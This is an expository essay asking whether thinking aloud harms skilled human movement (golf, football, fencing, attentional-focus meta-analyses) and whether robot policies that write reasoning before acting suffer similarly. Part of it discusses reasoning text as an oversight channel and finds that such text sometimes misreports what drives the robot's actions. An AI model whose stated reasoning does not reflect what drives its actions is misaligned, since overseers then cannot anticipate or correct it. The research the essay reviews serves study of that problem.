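# Does thinking aloud disrupt robots' control the way it disrupts skilled people?

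## What is being compared when people and robots think aloud?

A golfer who describes a putt and a robot arm that writes a paragraph before it moves both put the control of a movement into words. In people this is verbalization, and it can happen during the movement or afterwards. In robots it is written reasoning, which is text about the scene, the plan or the next movement that the robot's software generates along with its motor commands. Psychologists have studied verbalization in people for decades and have often found that skilled people do worse when they attend to their movements or describe them. Researchers began to train robots to write this kind of text only around 2024, partly in the hope that people could read it and step in when it was wrong.

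The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* describes one of the human experiments, in which Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson had 80 golfers learn an unfamiliar putt, spend several minutes either describing it or doing something unrelated, and then try the putt again. Describing it made the more skilled golfers putt worse. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm controlled by a program called DeepThinkVLA. When told to turn on a stove, the program generates a short paragraph before the arm moves. The paragraph gives the positions of the stove, its knob and the arm, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove."

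Describing a putt seems to disturb a golfer's control, and written reasoning may disturb a robot's in the same way. If it does, builders have to choose between a robot whose reasoning people can read and one that moves well. But the resemblance may be shallow, in which case the golf results are of little use for understanding robots. To find out which is true, we need to know what happens inside the golfer and the robot.

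### How a movement becomes automatic

Beginners work from rules. A new golfer might keep a short list in mind (feet apart, wrists still, eyes on the ball) and check the items one at a time. *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) summarizes the standard account of how practice changes this. At first, a skill consists of separate steps that the learner holds in working memory, the small store of what a person is currently thinking about, and carrying them out takes most of the learner's attention. With practice, the steps combine into a routine that runs largely outside working memory and doesn't need constant attention. Psychologists call this automaticity.

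The account depends on a distinction between two kinds of memory. Declarative memory is knowing facts, such as that Paris is in France or that a putter should swing like a pendulum. Procedural memory is knowing how to do something. A person can have either without the other. Most cyclists cannot explain how they stay upright, and many people who can recite good putting advice still putt badly.

Researchers test whether a skill is automatic by giving people a second task to do at the same time. Beilock and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which ice hockey players steered a puck through a slalom while naming shapes on a screen. The experienced players handled the puck as well as before, while the novices got much worse. But novices tend to look down at the puck, so they may have done worse only because they couldn't watch the puck and the screen at once. A later golf experiment avoided this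 problem by having players listen for a target word while they putted. Experienced golfers again putted as accurately as they did in quiet, while novices got worse both at putting and at recognizing the words later.

If a practised movement doesn't need attention, attention might even harm it. Beilock and colleagues describe a proposal by the psychologist Rich Masters and others for how this could happen. When a skilled person watches a movement step by step, which psychologists call explicit monitoring, the fused routine breaks down into separate pieces, much like a beginner's. Each piece then has to start on its own, which takes longer and adds a chance of error at every transition. This is a hypothesis, and not everyone accepts its assumption that experts perform automatically. A short putt on an indoor carpet hardly changes from one attempt to the next, but a tennis player or a mountain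 biker has to keep adjusting, and some researchers hold that experts use automatic routines and deliberate control at the same time.

### From camera image to robot movement

In robotics, a policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. The policies that produce text belong to a family called vision-language-action policies, or VLAs. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the basic method. Engineers take a neural network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot movements. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first VLA.

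*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how RT-2 runs. The network receives a camera image and a prompt asking what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. It returns a string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of them specify where the gripper should go, three specify how it should rotate, and the last specifies how far it should open. After the arm moves a few inches, the network gets the same prompt with a new image and returns new numbers. A task can take dozens of these rounds.

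RT-2's numbers are action tokens. Tokens are the units, often fragments of words, that a language model reads and writes, and RT-2 treats movement as another kind of text. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts this approach with one in which a separate component generates the movement as continuous values. The survey's reference example is π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Its vision-language part, often called the backbone, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal state to produce the movement. It starts with random noise and adjusts it in several steps towards something the robot can execute.

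Most recent policies for robot arms output a sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out before the policy takes in a new image. The policy draws a chunk A = (a₁, …, a_H) from a probability distribution p(A | o), where H is the number of movements and o is the observation, made up of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. DeepThinkVLA uses H = 10. Policies use chunks partly because large networks are slow. Kadam and Parsa list about six outputs a second for OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, and one to three for the largest version of RT-2, while robots often need tens of commands a second. The drawback is that the robot acts on an out-of-date image while it carries out a chunk.

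With written reasoning, the policy first generates a text r from the observation o and then draws the chunk from p(A | o, r), so the text becomes part of the input to the movement. A policy trained to write first has learned to move using that text, whereas a golfer who thinks aloud is adding words to a routine that already works without them.

### What the robot writes, and why anyone wants it to

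Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the design. They trained a policy on existing robot recordings to which other AI models had added explanatory text. For an arm with the job of putting a carrot in a red bowl, the text runs roughly as follows:

| Part of the text | Content in the carrot example |
|---|---|
| Task | the carrot goes into the red bowl |
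| Plan | reach the carrot, grasp it, carry it to the bowl, let go |
| Subtask | the gripper already holds the carrot, so carry it to the bowl |
| Move | the bowl lies to the right, so "Move right" |

The full format also includes the gripper's position in the image and a box around each object. Other formats are much shorter. The policy in *CoTinyVLA* (2026), which has under a billion parameters, writes a plan once per task and then three short entries per action chunk: the current step, the state of the gripper and the next action.

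One reason to have robots write out their reasoning is to improve their actions. Zawalski and colleagues point out that a person told to put fruit on one plate and vegetables on another would first work out which is which, and would not rely only on "muscle memory". They wanted policies that could both reason and use learned skills. On this view, the text should help most in new situations, where conscious thought is also thought to help people. The golf experiments concern the opposite case, a movement that the person has already mastered.

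The other motive is oversight. Trinh and colleagues argue that a person can supervise a robot only if there is somewhere to read its intent and correct it in writing. Such a place is an oversight channel. In one of Zawalski and colleagues' trials, the arm failed to pick up a screwdriver, and the text showed that the policy had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. They also let an operator interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". A chatbot then rewrote the reasoning to fit the remark, and the policy continued from the corrected version, so the operator didn't need a joystick.

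### Four kinds of disruption

The word "disruption" is too loose for comparing golfers with robots because it covers at least four different problems. An experiment that measures one of them can easily miss the others.

Beilock and colleagues measured how many centimetres from the target each golf ball stopped and averaged the distances over 20 putts. Robot experiments usually report the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task, a much less precise measure. A carrot that lands on the rim of the bowl and drops in counts the same as one placed in the middle, so a robot could lose a good deal of precision without lowering its success rate.

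Movement can also become rougher while the outcome stays the same. A golfer might sink the putt with a hesitant swing, and researchers would notice only if they recorded the motion. Kadam and Parsa describe two ways this happens to robots. A robot that waits for the next chunk stops moving between chunks. A robot that computes the next chunk while still moving avoids the pause, but it can jerk if the new chunk follows a different path from the old one. Writing out its reasoning can make both problems worse because the computation takes longer. The project page for *ARC*, a 2026 method by anonymous researchers for adding reasoning to existing policies, reports speed and smoothness as well as success rates, and more robot studies could do the same.

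Thinking aloud can also slow responses. Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014) found in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* that commenting aloud on a driving scene delayed people's reactions to hazards. The robot equivalent is latency, the time from an observation until the action based on it is ready. A policy generates text one token at a time, and Zawalski and colleagues' format raised the count from 7 tokens per step to 350. How much the delay matters depends on the task. It matters less when the robot is reaching for a carrot on a table than when a person is reaching across that table, and a success rate from a scene where nothing else moves doesn't show the difference. Delays are also hard to compare across studies because, as Kadam and Parsa found, researchers report speed in several incompatible forms and on different hardware.

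Finally, a skill can be worse after the talking has stopped. Flegal and Anderson's golfers putted worse even though they were silent when they putted again. Robots in use have no direct counterpart to this. A policy's learning is stored in its weights, the numerical settings of the network, and generating text doesn't change them. The policy is the same once the text is cleared, so any lasting harm from written reasoning would have to come from training.

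Between them, human studies measure several of these four. Robot studies mostly measure success and latency, so "no harm" usually means that the robot completed no fewer tasks. Its arm may still have moved less smoothly than before.

### When the words come, and whether they do anything

The cases also differ in timing. The golfers described their putt after making it and before making it again, while the drivers talked during the task. DeepThinkVLA writes before every chunk of actions. In *TacitVLA* (2026), on tasks that require memory, the backbone adds an entry to a running ledger while the arm is moving, and the action expert does not use that entry for the chunk it is producing. In ARC, a separate model refreshes the reasoning in the background, about once a second in one example, and the policy acts on the latest version, which may be slightly stale. A robot could also write a log after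 acting, as a golfer might explain a shot after the round.

Learning to produce reasoning text can also change a policy, even if it writes nothing once deployed. TacitVLA's comparison therefore includes a version without this training, called No Reasoning. If a policy that writes reasoning outperforms No Reasoning, the improvement may come from the training rather than the writing. Isolating the effect of thinking aloud would require comparing a policy that writes with one that had the same training but writes nothing.

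Text causes a movement if changing the text, with everything else held fixed, changes the movement. In the notation above, p(A | o, r) then differs from p(A | o, r′) for some other text r′. If rewriting the text would leave the movement the same, the text only reports it. Text written after a movement can only report that movement, although it may influence the next one. Text written before a movement might cause it, but might not, so timing alone does not settle whether the text matters. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that their policy could write a plan and then deviate from it, though in practice text and movement usually agreed.

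Agreement between a robot's text and its movements is weak evidence that the text causes the movements, since the same camera image could produce both. Researchers therefore edit the text and check whether the robot's behaviour changes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) calls a correction actionable if it changes behaviour in the intended direction. Correcting the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy, had this effect. In DeepThinkVLA, correcting a false claim about whether the gripper held an object barely changed the sequence of actions the policy produced. Yet Trinh and colleagues found that swapping an object's name in DeepThinkVLA's text could send the arm to the wrong object. The same policy's text can therefore cause some aspects of a movement and only describe others, sometimes inaccurately.

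That last failure concerns faithfulness, which is how far the text reflects what produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes faithfulness as still poorly understood in robots. An overseer can anticipate the robot's actions if the text reliably reports them, but to correct the robot, the overseer needs text that causes those actions.

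Wrong text can send a robot's arm to the wrong place if the text causes the robot's actions, but not if it only reports them. Text that only reports can still take time to produce. With people, the worry is that even an accurate description may disrupt the skill, so that a golfer who correctly describes a putt plays the next one worse.

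## Does attending to their own movements make skilled people perform worse?

People can hardly describe a movement in detail without paying attention to it, so when golfers putt worse after describing a putt, the cause may be the attention rather than the words. Psychologists have studied attention by itself in many experiments in which people say a word or two at most. They usually give skilled people a reason to pay attention to some part of their own movement, then measure how well they perform the movement.

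### Golf, football and baseball

Beilock and colleagues recruited 21 students who had played golf for their high school for at least two years or had a handicap below 8. (A handicap is roughly the number of strokes over par that a player needs for a round, so better players have lower handicaps.) The students putted on an indoor carpet from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away and tried to stop the ball on a square of red tape. After 20 practice putts, they took 20 while monitoring their swing and saying "stop" at the exact moment the club head came to rest. They took another 20 while listening to recorded tones and saying "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. The order of the two conditions varied between golfers.

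The balls stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when the golfers paid attention to their swing, compared with 13.7 cm when they listened for tones and 15.1 cm in practice. Paying attention to the swing was 1.26 standard deviations worse than listening for tones and 0.94 worse than practice. Psychologists often count a gap of 0.8 as large. Listening for tones made no reliable difference compared with practice.

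The golfers spoke one word aloud in both conditions, so speaking can't explain the gap. Neither task seems to have been much harder than the other, since the golfers missed a tone or forgot to say "stop" on only about 3% of putts. The ball had already left the club by the time they said "stop", so whatever spoiled the putt happened earlier, while they were waiting to say it.

The same researchers then had 20 right-footed students dribble a football through a line of six cones as fast as they could. Ten had played competitively for 13 years on average, and the other ten had about a year of organized play. In one condition, a tone sounded at a random moment, and the players said whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or the outside of the foot. In the other, they heard a list of words and repeated "thorn" whenever it came up. Each player completed both conditions with the right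 foot and with the left. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Players and foot | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

When experienced players used their right foot, attending to it made them slower than listening for a word did, by 1.62 standard deviations. When they used their left foot, attending to it made them faster, by 1.25 standard deviations. Novices were somewhat faster when they attended to either foot. So harm from attention seems to depend on how well practised the particular movement is, which can differ between a person's two feet.

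The left-foot results also help with a worry about the golf experiment, that reporting on your own movement may simply be more distracting than listening for a sound. If it were, it should have slowed the experienced players' left feet too, and it didn't. But the samples are small, with ten players in each group and each player's average based on two runs. Everyone also did the practice runs first, and the novices were faster afterwards whatever they attended to, so part of their improvement probably came from warming up.

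*The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics* (Toner and Moran, 2011) describes a similar experiment that Rob Gray ran with expert baseball players in 2004. When a tone sounded, the batters had to indicate whether the bat was moving up or down. Their swings varied more than usual from one to the next, and the sequence and relative timing of the stages of the swing changed.

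These experiments drew interest partly because of choking, which is when a skilled person fails under pressure at something they can normally do. In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Beilock and Carr argued that pressure leads people to attend to the steps of a skill they perform better without doing so. They also had people putt with a "funny putter", which was S-shaped and oddly weighted. Experienced golfers putted worse with it than with a normal club, while novices did about as well with either, presumably because they had no settled routine to disrupt.

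If golfers play worse when told to watch their swing, then attention can harm performance, but pressure may do so in some other way. Toner and Moran describe a study by Collins and colleagues of elite weightlifters who deliberately altered their technique in competition. Some moved less consistently than in training but still made their lifts.

### Attention to the body or to its effect

Gabriele Wulf and two colleagues began a separate line of research in 1998. They put learners on a ski simulator, a platform on wheels that the rider pushes from side to side. They told one group to press with the outer foot and another to press on the outer wheels, which were directly under the feet. The learners who thought about the wheels made wider movements. In a second experiment, people balanced on a tilting platform. Those who attended to markers in front of their feet kept it more level than those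 who attended to their feet. Both differences appeared in later tests, when nobody reminded the learners what to attend to.

An internal focus is attention to one's own body movements, and an external focus is attention to their effect in the world. Wulf and Lewthwaite (2010), in *Effortless Motor Learning?*, list further studies in which people performed better with an external focus. Basketball players shot free throws more accurately when they thought about the rim rather than the wrist, and expert golfers hit more accurate pitch shots when they thought about the swing of the club rather than the swing of their arms. Wulf and Lewthwaite hold that an external focus is better for beginners too, which conflicts with Beilock and colleagues' finding that novices dribbled faster when they attended to the foot.

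Wulf's experiments and Beilock's are not evidence for the same thing. Beilock's golfers watched the head of the club and Gray's batters watched the bat. In Wulf's terms both had an external focus, since a club is not part of the body, and "think about the swing of the club" is the instruction that *helps* in Wulf's golf studies. Unlike these golfers and batters, the footballers had an internal focus. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that what people have to do with their attention matters. Keeping the swing of the club in mind requires only loose attention, whereas catching the instant the club stops requires following the movement closely throughout. But nobody designed these experiments to separate these two uses of attention.

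The researchers also made different comparisons. Beilock and colleagues found that experienced players did worse when attending to the movement than they had in practice. In several of Wulf's studies, including those on the ski simulator, the balance platform and golf pitch shots, people with an internal focus did about as well as people given no instruction, and people with an external focus did better than both. In those studies, it seems that thinking about the effect improved people's performance and that they did no worse for thinking about the body.

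Wulf's side replies that people given no instructions may be thinking about their bodies anyway. When a few researchers asked them, they tended to report an internal or mixed focus. Other experiments do find that an internal focus harms performance compared with no focus instruction. Strick, Markwell and colleagues (2023), in *The location of an internal focus of attention differentially affects motor performance*, had people do standing long jumps while thinking about their toes, knees, hips or arms. All four produced shorter jumps than the control condition, and thinking about the knees was worse than thinking about the arms.

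### How much of the effect is reporting bias?

*Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 73 studies of immediate performance, with 1,824 participants, and 40 studies of learning, with 1,274. Wulf was a co-author. The analysis excluded experiments like Beilock's and Gray's, because attention to "the skill" can be internal in one study and external in another. An external focus produced better results than an internal one on every measure, and its advantage did not differ reliably between novices and experts, between children and adults, or between healthy people and patients.

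Averages like these can overstate an effect if journals prefer positive results, because small studies reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect, and the rest may go unpublished. Chua and colleagues tested for this by excluding the significant results that favoured an external focus and averaging the rest. That average still favoured an external focus, and they concluded that no amount of reporting bias could account for the effect.

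McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, disagreed. Chua's test works if journals treat all the other results alike. But editors may be more willing to publish a result that narrowly misses significance in the expected direction than one that points the other way, in which case the estimate is still biased after Chua's subtraction. McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models to the same studies. The models combined different assumptions about whether there is a true average effect, whether it varies between studies, and whether and how reporting is biased. Models that fitted the data better counted more towards the final estimate.

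The table shows the average advantage of an external focus, in standard deviations, before and after this correction. In the last row, a positive number means an advantage for thinking about something far from the body, such as the ball's landing point, over something near it, such as the club.

| Outcome | Chua and colleagues | McKay and colleagues, corrected | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
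| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Learning, same task later | 0.58 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.74 |
| Learning, altered task later | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.21 to 0.62 |
| Economy of muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 | −0.35 to 0.69 |
| Far against near focus | 0.22 | −0.01 | −0.38 to 0.30 |

For immediate performance, the data were almost six times more likely if there is no average effect than if there is one, which is moderately strong evidence against an effect. For learning, the ratio was only 1.3 and the interval runs from slight harm to a large benefit, so the question is still more open than the title of McKay's paper implies.

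Attention could still matter in some settings even though the average effect is near zero. McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effect on immediate performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If it follows a bell curve, an external focus would help by 0.4 or more in about a sixth of settings and hurt by that much in another sixth. Nobody knows which settings these are, and some of the variation may come from differences in method. McKay and colleagues also did not examine whether participants followed their instructions, since no validated check exists. If many participants returned to their usual focus, the experiments would understate the effect of attention.

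Neither Chua nor Wulf seems to have published a reply, but Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026) reanalysed 200 effect sizes from this literature in *Beyond the pooled mean*. They found an uncorrected average of 0.38 for immediate performance. They then applied an older correction called trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies scatter evenly around the average. It added two studies to the 100 on performance and lowered the average by only 0.09. They therefore consider the recommendation to use an external focus fairly stable.

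That is a much milder correction than McKay's. Trim-and-fill assumes that the missing studies are the ones with the most extreme unfavourable results. It doesn't account for journals selecting results for statistical significance, which is the more plausible problem here, so McKay's estimate seems the better guide. Both teams agree that something is wrong with the published record. Zeng and colleagues found the kind of lopsided results that bias produces for four of the five outcomes. They also found that 14 of 100 performance results favoured an internal focus.

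Better new experiments would do more to settle the question than another reanalysis. None of the studies in Chua's collection was preregistered, meaning no one had recorded the hypothesis and planned analysis beforehand. Nevo, Halperin and Ziv (2024) did preregister their study, *Do the effects last?* Thirty physical education students putted from two metres on four days. Each day they took 15 putts while concentrating on the pendulum movement of their arms, 15 while concentrating on the same movement of the club, and 15 with a neutral reminder about where to stand.

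Overall, the instructions made no reliable difference, but practice cut the average error from 35 cm on the first day to 24 cm on the last. Nevo and colleagues also looked at each day separately, in an unplanned analysis. On the first day, the students missed by 38.5 cm when they thought about their arms, 34.2 cm when they thought about the club and 32.8 cm with the neutral reminder. The difference disappeared by the second day and did not return. Nevo and colleagues suspect that novelty explains the early gap, but this analysis can't show that. They chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.6, so they could have missed a small lasting effect.

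Few older studies have been replicated. FORRT, an open-science organization that keeps an atlas of replications, lists two replications from a 2025 sports science project by Murphy and colleagues. It records the replication of *Further Evidence for an External Focus of Attention in Running* as a failure, with an effect size incompatible with the original, and that of *Effect of Attentional Focus Strategies on the Biomechanical Performance of the Drop Jump* as a success. New meta-analyses still report averages that are not corrected for bias. *The farther, the better?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports an advantage of 0.59 for a distant external focus over an internal one. This average comes from eleven studies whose results vary widely. A routine test found no bias, but it has little power with so few studies.

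Most of this research used beginners, and there is little evidence on athletes. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance*, another meta-analysis, found only four suitable studies, on baseball, table tennis and golf, and no significant difference between internal and external focus. In *A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers*, skilled junior skiers completed slalom runs while thinking about rotating their skis, thinking about rotating their ankles, or just doing their best, with no significant differences between the three conditions. The researchers suggest that the skis were too close to the body to be a useful external focus. They might be right, but almost any null result could be explained in a similar way.

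McKay's correction doesn't apply directly to the experiments by Beilock and Gray, because Chua had left them out. Beilock's effects are also several times larger than the ones that disappeared. But her samples were small, and hardly anyone in the field preregistered studies at the time, so the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones.

### What happens to the movement itself

Gray (2011) writes in *Links Between Attention, Performance Pressure, and Movement in Skilled Motor Action* that attention may change how much a movement varies from one attempt to the next, how the joints work together, how economical the movement is, and what strategy the person uses to control it.

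Wulf and Lewthwaite write mainly about economy of movement. In a 2004 experiment, people curled a weighted bar while electrodes recorded the electrical activity in their arm muscles. The muscles were less active when people thought about the bar than when they thought about their arms, although the weight was the same. A later study found lower biceps activity even compared with no instruction. The effect on muscle activity was the largest in Chua's analysis, at 0.83, but it came from 12 studies with 216 participants in total. McKay's correction reduced it to 0.06, with an interval wide enough to include a sizeable benefit.

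Toner and Moran measured variability by attaching a motion sensor to the putters of 14 expert golfers. Their handicaps ranged from 0 to 6, so they were clearly better players than many in Beilock's sample. Each golfer putted from 2.5 metres, 20 times normally and 20 times while correcting a flaw the researchers had pointed out in their stroke, such as a putter path that drifted to the left. The sensor data confirmed that they all made the change. Their strokes became slower and much less consistent, by 1.4 standard deviations, but they did not reliably score worse.

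So the golfers' strokes got rougher, but their scores didn't fall. Toner and Moran suggest that experts can compensate within a stroke, letting one part vary to make up for another. Alternatively, because the golfers were fixing real faults, the corrections may have helped about as much as the extra effort hurt. The scoring was also coarse, so a small loss of accuracy might not have changed the scores. A putt earned five points if it went in, three if it caught the lip of the hole, two if it went past and one if it fell short.

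### Watching a movement and trying to control it

Some researchers think that merely observing a movement harms performance, and others think the harm comes from trying to control it. Toner and Moran compared the two in a second experiment, with 18 expert golfers. In one condition, the golfers corrected a flaw in their stroke, as before. In another, they changed nothing and reported after each putt where on the putter face they had struck the ball.

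Reporting the strike point lowered the experts' scores compared with normal putting but left the stroke as consistent as before. Correcting a flaw disturbed the stroke but did not reliably lower scores. Scores in these two conditions did not differ reliably from each other, so the data don't show that monitoring a stroke is worse for experts than correcting it.

van Ginneken, Poolton and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effects of conscious monitoring and conscious control on motor performance*, came to the opposite view. They had 46 students with little experience of darts throw 180 darts each. Half of the students got instructions to "be aware of" how the arm moved or how the dart flew, depending on the block of throws. The other half got instructions to "think about" how the arm *should* move or how the dart *should* fly. The researchers concluded that conscious control affects performance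 more than monitoring does.

Their evidence for this is weak. Neither kind of instruction had a reliable effect on its own. Among students told to control their throws, those who scored high on a questionnaire about consciously controlling their movements did worse in the second block, whether it concerned the arm or the dart. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, which explained about 10% of the variation in the outcome. They had also tested 15 possible effects and combinations of effects. If those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than half the time. The participants were also novices, so the study couldn't show a practised routine being disrupted.

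The two studies therefore don't settle whether attending to their own movements makes skilled people perform worse. Toner and Moran's study is more relevant to skilled people, and it shows that merely having to notice something about the stroke can make a player lose points.

### Do real experts attend to their movements?

The philosopher Barbara Montero has argued for years against the idea that experts perform best when they don't attend to their movements. Montero holds that the laboratory evidence comes from people who are not elite performers and from tasks that nobody performs seriously, while elite performers often attend to what their bodies are doing and benefit from it. Toner and Moran (2016), in *On the importance of critical thinking*, defend a related position against Wulf, arguing that elite athletes need to alternate between an internal and an external focus to keep improving.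 Wulf had responded to an earlier version of their argument by saying that they misunderstood the research.

Montero is right about the participants, at least in the best-known experiments. Beilock's golfers and the footballers were good student players, and even Toner and Moran's golfers were amateurs. Chua and colleagues list studies of people nearer the top, such as expert boxers, marksmen and balance acrobats. But those studies belong to the literature on internal and external focus, where the average effect on immediate performance mostly disappears after correction.

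The tasks are odd too. No batter needs to know during a swing whether the bat is going up or down, and other researchers have called that task "contrived and arbitrary". In another experiment, golfers had to repeat a coaching point aloud as they putted. Toner and Moran designed their study to answer this complaint. Golfers do adjust their strokes in competition, and they might well want to know where the ball met the putter. Noticing this still made them putt worse. So at least some of the harm remains when the task is more natural and the players are better.

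The same study also gives Montero some support. Halfway through the normal condition, in which golfers putted in their usual way, Toner and Moran asked each golfer to say aloud what they were thinking about during a putt. The golfers reported 2.2 thoughts on average, 1.4 of them about technique. They still putted better in this condition than when they had to monitor the strike point, so experts can evidently have technical thoughts and perform well.

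However, only 0.5 of those thoughts per golfer concerned body movements. Another 0.6 concerned the club, 0.3 the rhythm of the stroke, and the rest the target or the ball. Each golfer reported on just one putt, and what people say when asked may differ from what they were thinking. The finding fits a middle position, in which experts think about their technique but choose what to think about, and rarely choose to focus on how a limb is moving.

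Montero's claim that skilled people can benefit from attending to their movements is harder to check, because the benefit may come later. A golfer who takes a swing apart to rebuild it expects to play worse for a while. Beilock and colleagues accept that attention to the steps of a skill may help in practice, when the aim is to change the movement, even if it hurts performance at the time. They distinguish this from attention to plans beforehand and results afterwards, which they expect to help experienced people. In their own left-foot test, experienced players gained from attending to a less polished part of their game. The critics have not overturned what Beilock and colleagues found about the effect of step-by-step attention on a practised movement while it is going on.

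### Who is affected, and by how much

The people most clearly at risk of performing worse are good players who have to keep track of one prescribed detail of a movement they have practised for years. In Beilock's experiments, this added about 4 cm (a bit less than the radius of a golf hole) to the average error of a short putt, and a second and a half to a seven-second dribble. Both increases are measured against practice and are likely to be overestimates. Toner and Moran's golfers showed the same kind of loss on a different task, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is a fluke.

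In these experiments, the same kind of attention did not harm novices or experienced people using a weaker limb, and it seemed to help them. The general advice to think about the ball instead of the body has an immediate benefit close to zero on average, according to the best current estimate, though it may still help learning. None of these experiments tested top professionals in an important competition, so the size of the effect for them is unknown.

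The most informative result also has the weakest support. The claim that attention hurts the practised version of a skill but helps the unpractised version in the same person comes from ten experienced footballers, who each ran the course twice per condition. There appears to be no large preregistered replication.

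## Does describing a movement in words do harm of its own?

Beilock's golfers said one word per putt and watched the club while they swung it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (Flegal and Anderson, 2008), golfers instead wrote about a putt for five minutes and then putted again. If they did worse afterwards, it can't be because writing competed with the stroke, since they had finished writing before they putted.

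### Five minutes of writing between putts

The 80 golfers first putted from 183 cm until they had sunk three in a row. Half of them, chosen at random, then spent five minutes writing down how they had done it, including every detail they could remember, "regardless of how insignificant it may strike you". The other half spent those five minutes rating the pleasantness of words unrelated to golf. Everyone then putted until they had again sunk three in a row, and Flegal and Anderson counted the attempts.

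Each half contained 20 better and 20 weaker golfers. The better golfers who had described the putt needed about twice as many attempts as those who had rated words, and did no better than the weaker golfers. In the paper, the weaker golfers who had described the putt had only a slight advantage over those who had rated words, which could easily be chance, although the University of Michigan announced that describing it had "helped" them.

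Accuracy probably fell by less than half, even though the golfers needed twice as many attempts. Suppose a golfer has the same chance p of sinking every putt. The average number of attempts needed to sink three in a row is then (1 + p + p²)/p³, which is about 7 if the golfer sinks two-thirds of putts and 14 if the golfer sinks half. That drop in accuracy would still be serious on a putt of under two metres. The measure is also noisy. For a golfer who sinks half of all putts, the standard deviation of the count is about 12, so a few unlucky people can noticeably shift the average of a group of 20.

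The better golfers were only moderately good. They reported an average score of 42.5 for nine holes, where par is usually about 36, so they would finish a full round roughly 13 over par. The weaker group averaged 54.6. Beilock's golfers were stronger than both groups. Flegal and Anderson therefore found harm to players of middling ability, and Flegal told the University of Michigan that a player like Tiger Woods probably wouldn't be affected.

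The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of describing the putt in words from the effect of paying attention to it. A third group that silently replayed the putt in their minds for five minutes would have helped separate the two. Flegal and Anderson think the words matter, but their evidence for this comes from research on faces, in which people who only pictured a face remembered it as well as usual.

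### Faces, wine and fencing

That research began with a 1990 experiment in which people watched a video of a bank robbery. Of those who then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, 38% later picked the robber out of a set of eight faces, compared with 64% of those who had done something else. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing, and it was controversial for years because some laboratories couldn't reproduce it. In 2014 many independent laboratories repeated the experiment together. Jonathan Schooler, who had helped to discover the effect, reviewed their results in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014) and called the support for it "unequivocal". The evidence for faces is good, but these experiments didn't test whether the same thing happens to movements.

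Describing something is usually thought to harm people's memory of it when they can perceive much more than they can put into words. In a wine-tasting study, describing a wine made moderately experienced drinkers worse at recognizing it later, but had no reliable effect on novices, who perceive little, or on experts, who have the vocabulary. Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, looked for the same pattern in memory for movements. They showed 92 people short clips of fencing sequences. After each clip, people spent five minutes either describing it in writing or doing a word puzzle, and then tried to pick it out from four similar clips. The table shows the share they got right.

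| Experience of fencing | After a word puzzle | After describing the clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| Recreational | 93% | 81% |
| Instructors and top-level athletes | 97% | 96% |

Describing the clip helped novices, hurt recreational fencers and made no difference to experts. The experts got almost everything right, so the test may have been too easy to show a small effect on them. It also measured how well people remembered someone else's movements, not how well they fenced.

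Even so, the bottom row casts doubt on the subtitle of Flegal and Anderson's paper, *Or why those who teach can't do*. They suggest that instructors may gradually lose some of their skill because they constantly have to put it into words. But they sorted their golfers by score and did not compare teachers with other players. The experts in the fencing study included people who describe fencing for a living, and describing it did them no harm. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson similarly expected professionals to be less susceptible because they have practice in talking about what they do. By that reasoning, teachers should be among the people least at risk.

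### Attempts to repeat the golf result

Lewis and Dawkins (2015), in *Local Navon letter processing affects skilled behavior*, repeated part of the golf experiment at Cardiff University. They also tried a task from research on face recognition, in which people see a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, such as a B made of Ds, and name the small letters. To do this, they have to ignore the large letter, which is easier to see. In earlier experiments, people were worse at recognizing faces immediately after a few minutes of this task.

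In the first Cardiff experiment, 20 regular golfers each did four tasks in varying order. They described their putting in writing, read a newspaper, named large letters and named small letters. After each task they putted from 2.1 m until they had sunk three in a row. They needed more attempts after naming small letters than after naming large ones. But they did not do reliably worse after describing their putting than after reading the newspaper, so the experiment did not reproduce Flegal and Anderson's result.

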